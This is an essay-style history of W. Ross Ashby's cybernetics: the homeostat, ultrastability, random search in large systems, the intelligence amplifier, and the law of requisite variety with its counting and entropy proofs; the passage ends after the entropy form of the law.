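# W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, Design for a Brain and the law of requisite variety

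## The homeostat and the principle of ultrastability, 1941–1952

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out a theory of how a machine could come to behave adaptively without anyone telling it how. Four years later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he proved a limit on all regulation. While working towards the first book, he built the homeostat, a machine to check his reasoning.

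Ashby took a degree in zoology at Cambridge and trained in medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. In May 1928, while still a student, he began a journal about how the brain works and kept it until he died. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, counts 7,189 pages in 25 volumes. His daughter Jill writes in ashby.info's *Biography* that for years the journal had nothing to do with his paid work. He was a psychiatrist at a Hertfordshire mental hospital from 1930, a pathologist at St Andrew's Hospital in Northampton from 1936, and a researcher at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester, from 1947 to 1959. After a short and unpopular spell as director of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, he moved to the University of Illinois and stayed there until he retired in 1970.

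Ashby had the central idea in November 1940, just after an illness that matched no textbook description. He wrote that he felt as if he had "swallowed a rainbow", and that the next page of his journal held the essential discovery. By 1941 he had a 197-page manuscript, "The Origin of Adaptation", but the published theory took another eleven years.

### The kitten and the fire

Ashby hung the whole argument on one homely example. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer as the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Heredity cannot fix this in detail. Ashby put the human genes at about 50,000 and the neurons at about ten thousand million, so the genes are far too few to specify the connections. (Modern counts, with fewer genes and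 more neurons, widen the gap.)

A designer cannot make each part "correct" and then assemble the parts, because whether a part's behaviour is correct depends on what the other parts are doing. A given movement of the tongue, for example, is right when the teeth are parting but wrong when they are closing. Ashby also rejected any explanation by purpose. The cat moves back because its physical state at that moment allows nothing else, not because it will later be better off. He wanted to know how a machine of that kind could reorganise itself, and why the reorganisation should usually be an improvement.

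Ashby needed a vocabulary to make the question exact. He defined a variable as anything a pointer on a dial can show, and a system as a list of variables chosen by the experimenter, not the physical object itself. The system's state is the set of readings at one instant. When the system is released from a state, its readings trace a path, and the *field* is the set of paths from every possible starting state. A system is *state-determined* ("absolute" in the 1952 book) if its present state fixes what it does next, however it arrived there. A pendulum described only by its angle is not state-determined, because it could be moving either way at the bottom of its swing, but adding the angular velocity makes it so.

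Quantities left off the list can still affect the system's behaviour. If someone lengthens the string from 40 to 60 centimetres, the pendulum follows a new path from the same angle and velocity, so the field has changed. Ashby relied heavily on the converse: if a state-determined system starts behaving in a new way, a quantity not on the list must have changed value.

### Adaptation as stability

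Ashby used the term *essential variables* for the variables that must stay within limits if an animal is to live. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no serious effect. Ashby defined survival as a path that takes no essential variable outside its limits.

Ashby modelled adaptation on the way the body regulates itself. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and about 0.18 per cent. When it falls, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose and appetite increases. When it rises, insulin makes the liver take up glucose and the kidneys excrete the excess. Ashby proposed that learned behaviour is likewise adaptive if it keeps the essential variables, such as blood glucose, within their limits. Engineers call a system stable in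 a region if its path never leaves that region, so on this definition adaptation is a kind of stability.

The stability has to be that of the animal and its surroundings together. A cat's muscles change its distance from the fire, the distance changes the heat on its skin, and the heat acts back on the muscles through the nerves, so the feedback loop includes the cat's surroundings. Similarly, sweating cools a body only if the surrounding air is not already saturated. Joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one, and joining two unstable systems can produce a stable one. So it makes no sense to ask whether a kitten's brain is adapted without specifying its surroundings.

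Ashby himself pointed out that, on his definition of adaptation, the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse seems to have been better adapted than Archimedes. He did not really answer this objection. He said that the question was not easy, that he was concerned mainly with simpler creatures, and that much human activity (houses, fires, the springs and brakes of a car) does keep essential variables within narrower limits. He also set aside behaviour that serves the species at the individual's expense. The definition is best read as a working one for animals looking after themselves.

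### How an ultrastable system works

The last kind of variable in the apparatus is the *step-function*, which stays constant until the system reaches certain critical states, then jumps to a new value. The resistance of an electrical fuse, for example, stays low until the current reaches a certain value, then jumps.

Ashby argued that animals must contain step-functions. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something has changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would have varied. Whatever it is made of, it has behaved as a step-function. The same reasoning applies to an animal that reacts in one regular way before learning and another afterwards.

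When a step-function jumps, the field of the other variables changes. The new field determines whether the system is heading for a critical state, at which a step-function will jump again. This repeats until a field arises that does not lead to a critical state. Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it is state-determined and has so many step-functions that running out is not a concern.

Ashby illustrated the process with a drawing of four fields. The system has two main variables, so its state is a point on a plane, and the critical states form a closed boundary around a region of that plane.

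In field I the point starts at X, inside the region, and follows a path outwards to the boundary at Y. There a step-function jumps, and field II replaces field I. In field II the path from Y reaches the boundary again at Z, where a second jump produces field III. Field III contains a resting state inside the region, but the path from Z leads further out, and a third jump produces field IV. In field IV the path from Z runs inwards to a resting state, where the point stops. Field IV then persists, because the point meets no more critical states and so no more step-functions jump.

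A bad field destroys itself, and a tolerable one persists because nothing disturbs it, so the process doesn't compare fields or search for a good one. A field's survival also depends on where the point is. Field III failed because of the point's position, and a field can survive from one starting point even though other paths in it lead out. For this reason, Ashby admitted that his statement that the system selects stable fields was "not rigorously true". He relied on practical factors, which he introduced later, to make it true enough.

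In an animal, the critical states must also lie inside the lethal limits, because a fatal trial ends the search. The kitten's nervous system then changes when the skin is too hot, before the kitten is badly burned.

Ashby went on to claim that ultrastability was necessary, but his proof covers only animals that adapt by trial and error in a strict sense. The frog's heart establishes that step-functions exist. To get from there to ultrastability, he postulated that the animal makes trials only while something irritates it, that each new trial differs from the last but is no better, and that the trials stop at the first that brings relief. The pond microorganism *Stentor*, as Jennings described it, comes close to this. Under a steady cloud of carmine particles, it bends aside, then reverses the current of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. The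 proof does not cover a creature whose second attempt benefits from the failure of its first.

### Turing's advice and the building of the machine

Ashby first recorded a design for a machine in his journal in November 1946. That month the mathematician Alan Turing, who was working on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early digital computer, wrote to advise him to do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine" (quoted on ashby.info). According to Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, Turing reasoned that a computer with a suitable set of instructions in its memory can model any other machine, so the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" in the way Ashby had described.

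Turing was right in principle, and Ashby came to agree. The Archives Hub catalogue lists a later letter in which Ashby tells Turing that the homeostat is built and that he thinks the ACE could imitate it. Greif attributes the difference between them to what each man wanted from a model. Turing wanted a formal description that a computer could run, while Ashby wanted a physical device that would cope with a real and changing environment.

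Ashby built the homeostat at Barnwood House with his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, as a sideline to their work on enzymes, using four former Royal Air Force bomb control units. It first worked on the evening of 16 March 1948, after wiring mistakes and a burn-out.

The homeostat has four identical units. On top of each is a pivoted magnet, and the angles by which the four magnets deviate from centre are the main variables. Ashby described the path of the signal through a unit:

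1. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough set up a gradient of voltage along it, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet is pointing.
2. That voltage goes to the grid of a valve (a vacuum tube), which produces an output current roughly proportional to the deviation. At the centre the output is zero.
3. The current goes to the other three units and also back to the unit it came from.
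4. On arrival it passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets what fraction gets through. It then flows through a coil that turns the receiving magnet.

So every magnet pushes on every other. Ashby wrote the balance of forces on magnet $i$, with deviation $x_i$, as

$$m\,\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2} = -k\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} + l(p-q)\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j$$

where $m$ reflects the magnet's inertia, $k$ the friction of the vane in the water, $l$ the valve, and $p$ and $q$ the voltages at the ends of the trough. The coefficient $a_{ij}$ is the strength and direction of the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$. If friction is large compared with inertia, the term on the left drops out, and a change in the unit of time absorbs the constants:

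$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j$$

The sixteen numbers $a_{ij}$ therefore determine the whole field. After a push, the magnets return to the centre for some values and move away from it faster and faster for others.

The parts described so far make an ordinary feedback device with adjustable knobs. A second circuit makes it ultrastable. Each unit has a uniselector, a stepping switch from telephone exchanges, which can take over from the hand controls. Each of its 25 positions connects different components and so gives different values of $a_{ij}$. When a magnet swings to about 45 degrees, its output current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the uniselector keeps stepping for as long as the relay stays closed. Four uniselectors give $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations.

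Ashby took the component values from a published table of random numbers, so that nobody could say he had wired in the answers. Once wired, the machine is determinate, and its four deviations and four switch positions fix what it will do next. A unit's setting does not change while its magnet moves within the 45-degree limits, so Haug is wrong to write that the units go on cycling through the random table as long as the electrical output is not zero.

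### What the homeostat did

Ashby published tracings of the magnets' movements. The simplest comes from one unit feeding back into itself through its uniselector. The unit was stable at first, and when he pushed the magnet aside, it returned. He then reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet swung past the critical angle, and the uniselector moved one step. The new setting happened to be stable, and the magnet came back to the centre. When he reversed the polarity again, the first three settings failed and the fourth restored stability.

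The search was short because a single unit obeys $dx/dt = ax$, and any negative $a$ returns the magnet to equilibrium. If about half of the wired values were negative, one trial on the first occasion and four on the second is roughly what tossing a coin would give. A random setting is much less likely to stabilize a larger system, and this became the main objection to the scheme.

In a better demonstration with two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of 2 on 1 to the uniselector. When he reversed his connection, the pair became unstable, and the uniselector's first new setting restored stability by reversing the other connection. This follows from the equation, since two units that each damp their own movement, so that $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are negative, are stable exactly when $a_{12}a_{21} < a_{11}a_{22}$. Reversing one cross-connection changes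 the sign of $a_{12}a_{21}$, and reversing the other changes it back. When Ashby reversed his connection a second time, the uniselector took three steps to restore stability, again by reversing the other connection. The machine made these corrections without any representation of the change he had made by hand.

The most telling test used a complication that Ashby had not thought of until the machine was finished. With three units running stably, he joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the uniselectors stepped, and it settled again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the settings it had reached kept it stable only with the fibre in place. The test is also the best reply to Turing's advice, because a simulation in 1946 would have contained only the disturbances its programmer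 had thought to include, whereas anyone could join two parts of a physical machine in a way its builder had not planned.

Ashby compared this with surgery on animals. Marina had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them crossed over, and when the wound healed the two eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that muscles and nerves are as much a part of the cerebral cortex's environment as a lever on a box, and that a reversal in the cortex can compensate for a reversal anywhere outside it. He also had to assume that the loss of binocular vision itself excites the brain strongly enough to trip its step-functions.

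Ashby also trained the machine. He pushed unit 1, and if unit 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing unit 3 to an extreme position, past its critical angle. After two such punishments, unit 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in the next two tests. Whether this counts as learning is open to question, and Ashby himself called it rudimentary.

### The autopilot connected in reverse

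Ashby used the example of an automatic pilot to show how the homeostat differs from ordinary feedback, which thermostats and steam-engine governors had long used. An automatic pilot properly connected to the ailerons corrects every roll of the aeroplane, and a homeostat with a gyroscope could in principle do the same. If the ailerons are connected in reverse, the automatic pilot makes a small roll larger and never stops doing so. The homeostat also makes the roll worse, but only until the deviation reaches the critical value. Its settings then change until it reaches one that lets it level the plane, and from then on it behaves like a normal autopilot.

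Ashby noted that to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, someone must adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six things specified, such as that it has step-functions and that their critical states lie within the limits of the essential variables. This leaves much less for a designer, or the genes, to specify, but the system must then search for settings that work, and an aeroplane controlled this way must stay in the air during the search.

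Ashby also imagined a mobile homeostat whose critical states would make it seek bright light. Battle reported building one in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015). A two-unit homeostat drove the wheels of a small robot and took new random settings whenever the light grew too dim. Many of the stable solutions it reached were "degenerate", with the robot spinning on the spot, but in one it settled into a steady orbit round the lamp.

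### Reception and the Macy conference

The machine made Ashby briefly famous, which he disliked. In January 1949, *Time* magazine called it "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". Haug reports that Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, described ultrastability as "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". Later writers often present the homeostat as an illustration of the law of requisite variety, though Ashby published that law eight years after finishing the machine.

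In March 1952 Ashby spoke in New York at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of meetings where the leading figures of cybernetics debated. His session, "Homeostasis", takes up 36 pages of the published transactions, according to the bibliography on ashby.info. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Inman Harvey, whom ashby.info quotes, describe the reception as sceptical, as if the audience suspected "a sleight of hand". Learning seemed to the audience much too complex to come from undirected random changes.

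Ashby answered that doubt in the book, which he had finished in December 1950. Natural selection, he pointed out, removes organisms that fare badly in their environment and replaces them with others that differ at random. Ultrastability does the same with settings of the nervous system. If blind variation and rejection have been enough to co-ordinate an animal's spinal reflexes and its biochemistry, the lack of direction cannot in itself be a fatal objection.

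The analogy is a reasonable answer to the charge of trickery but a weaker one to the question of time, because evolution has had so much of it. Ashby replied that a human life also contains a great many trials. An adult who puts the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib has practised for years on buttons, keyholes, shoelaces and corks. Ashby could not show whether that is enough trials for ten thousand million neurons. He conceded that the mathematical study of such systems had hardly begun and that he had no rigorous proof.

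## Search in large systems and the amplification of intelligence, 1952–1970

Ashby left the objections to the homeostat until chapter 11 of *Design for a Brain* and raised the most damaging ones himself. For each fault, he asked whether animals have it too. Designers of calculating machines want to outperform the brain, but Ashby wanted to copy it, so a fault that the homeostat shared with animals counted in its favour.

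One of these shared failures was helplessness against sudden lethal changes. The homeostat changes its settings only when a magnet swings too far, so it cannot avoid a danger that comes without warning. Suppose it controlled a relay that did nothing until the machine reached one particular state, and then released a powerful spring that dragged the magnets away from the centre. The machine would take no step to avoid that state. Ashby pointed out that traps catch animals in the same way, and that the first dose of a poison for vermin must be lethal. An animal that gets no warning from its own body is just as helpless. He cited Boyd and Nie's report of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother, smelling burning flesh, would find her leaning against the hot stove.

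This is rather weak support for the theory, since any creature that learned purely by trial and error would fail in the same situations, whatever its mechanism. The homeostat also has two other faults that animals don't share. It makes no partial progress, since every trial before the last achieves nothing, whereas a puppy gets a little steadier on its legs each day. It also has no memory of earlier adaptations. A child who learns two times three still remembers two times two, but a homeostat that adapts to environment A and then to B has to start again from nothing when it returns to A.

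### The arithmetic of random search

The homeostat can cope with two environments if they alternate. Ashby showed this by occasionally reversing one of its connections with a hand-operated switch. A setting that was stable for only one position of the switch lasted only until the next reversal, so the machine kept changing until it reached a setting that was stable for both. In his tracing, it needed only two tries.

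It would not be so lucky with many environments, because the odds multiply. Ashby supposed that a random setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the machine takes one second on average to find a setting for a single environment. For $N$ environments the average time is then

$$t = \tfrac{1}{10}\times 10^{N}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Three environments take 100 seconds, and twenty take about 3 billion centuries. Running the machine faster would not solve a delay that long.

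Ashby then considered a system of 1,000 variables, each with a chance $p = 1/2$ of becoming stable in any second. He calculated how long they would all take to become stable in each of three cases, but two of the times he printed are wrong.

| How the variables become stable | Average time | Ashby's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $1/p^N = 2^{1000}$ seconds | $3\times10^{291}$ centuries | $3\times10^{291}$ centuries |
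| One after another | $N/p$ | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| Independently, side by side | the time taken by the slowest | about half a second | about 11 seconds |

For the variables that settle one after another, Ashby multiplied by $p$ where his own formula divides by it. For the independent ones he gave $1/p$, which is two seconds, not half a second. That is also only the average for one variable, and the whole system is not stable until the slowest of the thousand has settled. About half of those still unstable settle in each second, so going from a thousand to one takes ten seconds, and the average for the whole set is slightly over eleven.

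The conclusion stands, because an error of this kind is negligible beside $10^{291}$ centuries. Ashby gave an everyday version with car number plates. Someone who wants to see ten cars in a row with the final digits 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will wait for about ten thousand million cars. If other cars are allowed to come in between, the wait falls to about a hundred. (Ashby wrote fifty, which is again too low.) Crystals grow in the second way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and could never form if they all had to fall into place at once, but a single molecule can join a crystal that already exists.

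### How likely is a large system to be stable?

These calculations assume a chance of success without deriving it. In the mathematical appendix, Ashby tried to find the actual chance for linear systems like the homeostat, whose coefficients $a_{ij}$ form a table, or matrix. Such a system returns to rest after a small push if every eigenvalue of the matrix (a number that gives the rate at which one pattern of movement grows or dies away) has a negative real part. Ashby asked how often this happens when the entries are random.

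Ashby could not find a general solution, so he experimented. He filled matrices with whole numbers between −9 and 9 from a published table of random numbers, then tested each for stability with Hurwitz's rule, which uses a series of determinants and does not require the eigenvalues. The work grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, so he could test only small matrices.

For two variables, the chance of stability is 1/4. Stability requires the sum of the matrix's two diagonal entries to be negative and its determinant to be positive, and each happens about half the time. If both variables damp their own movements, the chance rises to 3/4. Larger matrices were stable less often. Ashby said his results "prove little", but he recommended assuming that any large system is unstable until somebody shows otherwise.

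Checking the parts of a system separately does not show whether the whole is stable. Ashby gave a matrix of three variables in which each variable is stable alone and every pair is stable, but the three together are not. In another example, making one variable more stable in itself makes the whole system unstable.

### Systems of loosely joined parts

Ashby had so far assumed that every variable acts directly on every other. He now started from the opposite extreme, a set of small ultrastable systems with no connections between them. Such a set can be partly adapted, because some systems can be stable while others are still searching. It also keeps the adaptation it has achieved, because a change in one system does not disturb the rest.

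Some real animals are partly built like this. Ashby cited an experiment in which Parker fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating pieces of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials the anemone took only the meat. When Parker moved to the other side of the mouth, it accepted the paper again and had to relearn to reject it.

A collection of separate parts adapts quickly but can't act as a whole. Ashby thought a nervous system must be able to do both, and his example was someone learning to drive. At first, every attempt to change gear sends the car towards the pavement. The skilled driver still co-ordinates hands and feet, but changing gear no longer affects the steering, so part of learning to drive is learning to keep some actions independent of others.

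To get this mixture he used what he called *part-functions*, variables that stay constant for some periods and change during others. While such a variable is constant, it passes no disturbance on, so the parts on either side of it are independent. When it changes, they affect each other again. In this way the brain could be divided into parts for one task and joined up for another.

A little disturbance passing between the parts may even help. A small random knock will push a system resting close to its critical states into one of them, and the system will then change its settings, whereas a system resting near the middle of its range will keep them. Over time, knocks therefore remove the poor solutions that an ultrastable system would keep without them. This is one of the practical factors Ashby needed to support his loose claim that ultrastable systems select stable fields.

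Ashby reorganised this half of the book for the second edition of 1960. He removed the chapters on step-functions and added chapters on "Temporary Independence" and "Amplifying Adaptation", the second of which now closed the main argument. He called a system made of many ultrastable parts *multistable*. *Adaptation in the multistable system* sorts environments by how much their parts affect one another. Ashby discussed richly joined environments only briefly. In such an environment nearly everything has to be right at the same time, so the hopeless figure in the table applies again.

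Loose joining leaves another problem, which Ashby had noticed in his journal. According to the index on ashby.info, he concluded that a system that accumulates adaptations must direct its "disruptive feedback" fairly accurately to the right step-mechanisms. If a cat burns its paw, the feedback should change whatever made it reach for the fire, but not how it catches mice. Dividing the brain into parts makes this precision possible but does not explain how the feedback reaches the right part.

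The 1952 book also did not say how loose the joining had to be. Ashby returned to the question with Mark Gardner at the end of his career, in *Connectance of Large Dynamic (Cybernetic) Systems* (1970). They had a computer generate random systems in which each variable damped itself and only a fraction of the possible links existed. As that fraction rose, the systems went from mostly stable to mostly unstable, and the change was more abrupt in larger systems.

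Two years later Robert May, a physicist turning to ecology, gave the rule behind this in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). If each of $n$ variables left to itself returns to rest at a rate of 1, a fraction $C$ of the possible links exists, and the strengths of the links are random with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then a large system is almost certainly stable when

$$s\sqrt{nC} < 1$$

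and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1. Since $nC$ is roughly the number of links into each variable, a system with $s = 0.5$ can afford about four links per variable, however large it is. Many ecologists had believed that richer webs of species were steadier, and May's result put the burden of proof on them. It applies to links placed at random, which those in a real food web or brain are not. May himself observed that grouping the interactions into blocks improves the odds, and that is close to Ashby's remedy.

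### Can a machine outplay its designer?

A homeostat finds settings that its builder did not choose. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), Ashby asked whether a machine could in the same way become more skilled than its builder. He thought the old argument against this, that an effect cannot contain more than its cause, held for a machine that merely carries out its designer's instructions. But a designer can also let the machine vary its play at random and keep whatever wins. He has to supply the rules, a source of random variation and a way of telling a win from a loss. He does not have to know a winning strategy, and the machine is not limited to strategies he would have thought of.

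Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, supplied a measure for "more than the designer put in". He argued that to design something is to select it from the things it might have been. *Selection* narrows many possibilities to few and is measured by the fall in variety. If variety is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities, the unit is the bit, and one bit is a choice between two equally sized groups. Finding one card in a pack takes $\log_2 52$, or about 5.7 bits. A two-bit choice followed by a three-bit choice leaves about 0.7 of a bit still to be selected, whatever the method.

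The measure applies to the act of choosing rather than to the object chosen. In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each with ten possible intensities, the answer is about 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three finished drawings, the answer is about 1.6 bits. Both answers are right, because somebody else had done most of the selecting before the drawings reached the Queen.

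Several sources can therefore each contribute to a selection. A husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000, his wife reduces the choice to two models, and a coin toss decides between them. Ashby accepted the coin as a valid contributor. He called any source random if it had no connection with the problem. The digits of $\pi$ are fixed, but an experimenter could use them to allocate treatments in a farming experiment because they have nothing to do with the soil.

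### The intelligence amplifier

Ashby modelled his amplifier of intelligence on the power amplifier. A crane driver moves a light handle to raise a heavy load, but none of his effort goes into the load. The handle controls a flow of energy from a large reservoir, such as coal. Ashby compared this to a child who seems strong because his father does the lifting. An engineer who counts all the energy going in finds no amplification, but the crane lets a man loading a ship do a job he otherwise couldn't.

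Ashby then applied this to regulation. Suppose a water bath's temperature must be corrected up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit selections. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets back about 36 times as much selection as he put in. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, the extra selection must have a source. Here it comes from the bath, whose temperature determines which way the thermostat acts.

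The ashby.info index to Ashby's journal records his finding that briefing a deputy takes as much capacity as doing the job oneself. Delegating a single job therefore gains nothing, but a machine that embodies a rule can apply it every day without a new briefing.

The thermostat is a modest example, since its maker knows exactly what it should do. Ashby found a stronger example in mammals, whose genes build some basic regulators. After birth, these shape the cerebral cortex into a far more capable regulator than the genes could have built directly. Random variation and the environment supply the rest of the selection.

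Ashby then extended the argument to intelligence. He argued that solving almost any puzzle means selecting one element from a set, such as the right number of apples or the right line through a pattern of dots. Many intelligence tests score a child on the same ability. If intellectual power is "power of appropriate selection", and selection can be amplified, then intellectual power can be amplified too.

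He developed the proposal in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a paper in the collection *Automata Studies* (1956). The reservoir, corresponding to the crane's coal, was random variation. TIME's report *Intelligence Amplifier* quoted his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The difficulty is therefore in recognising the answer and reaching it in a feasible time.

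### One atom in the universe

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby used an extreme case to show that searching a large system need not take a hopelessly long time. Suppose someone wants to find one particular atom in the visible universe. Ashby multiplied rough figures for galaxies, suns, planets, dust particles and so on, and got about $10^{73}$ atoms. A machine that checked a million atoms a second would need roughly $10^{57}$ centuries to check them all. But suppose the searcher can ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on. Since $\log_2 10^{73}$ is about 242.5, 243 questions are enough. At one question a second, the search takes just over four minutes.

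The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes a test that can tell which half of the universe holds the atom. Ashby noted this assumption only in passing ("assuming it possible"), yet the speed of the search depends almost entirely on it. A test that can only check whether a given atom is the right one rules out one atom in $10^{73}$ with each failure, whereas a test that can compare halves of the universe already contains most of the information the searcher wanted. The chess machine has the same problem, because a lost game shows that something in the strategy was wrong but not which of the forty moves to change. Random variation can supply unlimited candidates, so the test of success limits how good an amplifier can be.

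Ashby imagined one part of a selecting machine vetoing the states of another, "no good, still no good", until an acceptable one appeared. The homeostat works this way, and the method is slow. Because Ashby saw no other way to build a selector, the slowness is harder to avoid.

Ashby replied that real systems usually divide into parts. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has about $10^{70}$ combinations, far too many to try one by one. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, and each part can be tested separately, the searcher can set the inputs one at a time in at most 1,250 trials. Ashby called such machines *reducible* and thought them so common that people fail to notice them. For example, turning a page of a book does not change the lights or make the clock run faster. He argued that no organised form of life could survive if everything affected everything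 else.

This answer, which he had also given for the brain in 1952, is a good one for machines and for much of ordinary life. It is weakest for the problems on which he most wanted to use the amplifier. He hoped for a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society. Yet in the opening chapter of the same book he named the economy, along with the cerebral cortex and the ant-hill, as a system too interconnected for the older methods of science, and warned that scientists often cannot vary one factor at a time in complex systems.

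## The law of requisite variety, 1956–1958

Ashby proposed a regulator with more than human capacity in the last chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Three chapters earlier, he had proved a limit on how much any regulator can do. The proof rests on two ideas, variety and constraint.

Ashby measured selection by the fall in variety, which he expressed either as a count of distinguishable elements or in bits. A string of twelve letters that contains only a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. Bits are convenient because independent varieties can be added. If a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife can tell only the sexes apart (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

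The number of distinguishable arrangements depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each in any of eight positions, can make 64 arrangements, but an observer far away cannot tell which arm is which and can distinguish only 36.

A *constraint* exists when less variety occurs than the parts would allow. The three lamps of a British traffic light show only four combinations, or 2 bits, although they could show eight, or 3 bits, if each went on and off independently.

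To connect variety with regulation, Ashby imagined choosing between two water baths after testing each for a day. The temperature record of the worse bath wanders, and a reader could tell from it when something hot or cold arrived. The record of the better bath is nearly flat and gives no such information. In the same way, passengers in an aeroplane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty. A regulator therefore keeps variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. A tortoise's shell does this passively, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and parry. The law is about this active kind of defence.

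### A game played on a table

Ashby described regulation as a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator), who can both see a table of outcomes. D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the one R wants.

Ashby began with tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. Without this restriction, a column could contain nothing but the desired outcome, and R could succeed by picking it every time and ignoring D. If R always picks the same column in one of Ashby's tables, every change of row changes the outcome.

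The limit follows by counting. Suppose the table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns, and R's replies, one for each row, produce $n$ different outcomes in all. A single outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most $c$ times in the table, and $n$ outcomes fill at most $nc$ cells. R's replies take up $r$ cells, one in each row. So $nc \ge r$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{r}{c}.$$

For example, suppose D picks a number from 0 to 5 and R picks a number from 0 to 2. The outcome is $D-R$, with 6 added if the result is negative. R's best replies are in bold.

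| D | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |

Without regulation there are six possible outcomes. R can reduce them to two, 0 and 3, and no strategy can do better, because $6/3 = 2$. In bits, D's variety is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58, and R's is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, so exactly 1 bit remains in the outcomes.

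If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the regulator's moves and the outcomes, all measured as logarithms, the result is

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

This is the *law of requisite variety*. When $V_D$ is fixed, only a larger $V_R$ can lower the minimum. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

The inequality says that $V_O$ must be at least $V_D - V_R$. Alex Ryan's *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) reverses it, making $V_O$ at most $V_D - V_R$, which would guarantee that regulators succeed instead of limiting what they can achieve.

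### Disturbances that the table absorbs

In many real situations, outcomes do repeat within a column, contrary to the rule. Ashby gave a table in which D has five moves but only three outcomes are possible if R always makes the same reply. The table itself absorbs some of the variety, as a tortoise's shell does.

The proof needs only a small change. If an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, it can appear up to $kc$ times in the table, so there must be at least $r/kc$ outcomes. In logarithms,

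$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R - \log_2 k.$$

Suppose that in the example above only the remainder after division by three matters, so that 0 and 3 count as the same outcome, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. Each outcome now appears twice in every column, which removes $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of variety. This is the bit that R could not remove, so R can now hold the outcome constant.

The same adjustment can be made when counting the disturbances. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) treats two states of the environment as one if they don't require different behaviour. Ryan counts disturbances the same way and adds in a footnote that this "does a lot of the work in the law".

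### The entropy form and Shannon's tenth theorem

Counting treats all possibilities alike, although some disturbances are much commoner than others. Ashby therefore proved the law again using entropy, which measures average uncertainty in bits and takes probabilities into account. Write $H(D)$ for the uncertainty about the disturbance, and $H(D\mid R)$ for what remains of it once R's move is known. $E$ stands for the outcome, as it affects the essential variables. The condition on the columns becomes $H(E\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R)$: for a given move by R, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

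$$H(D)+H(R\mid D) = H(R)+H(D\mid R) \le H(R)+H(E\mid R) \le H(R)+H(E).$$

The two sides of the equality are both the joint uncertainty of D and R. The next step uses the condition, and the last holds because knowing R's move cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. Rearranging gives

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - \bigl[H(R) - H(R\mid D)\bigr].$$

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) identifies the expression in square brackets as the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If D completely determines R's move, $H(R\mid D)$ is zero and the formula has the same form as before. If R moves at random without regard to D, the bracketed expression is zero, and R's moves do not lower the minimum, however many there are.

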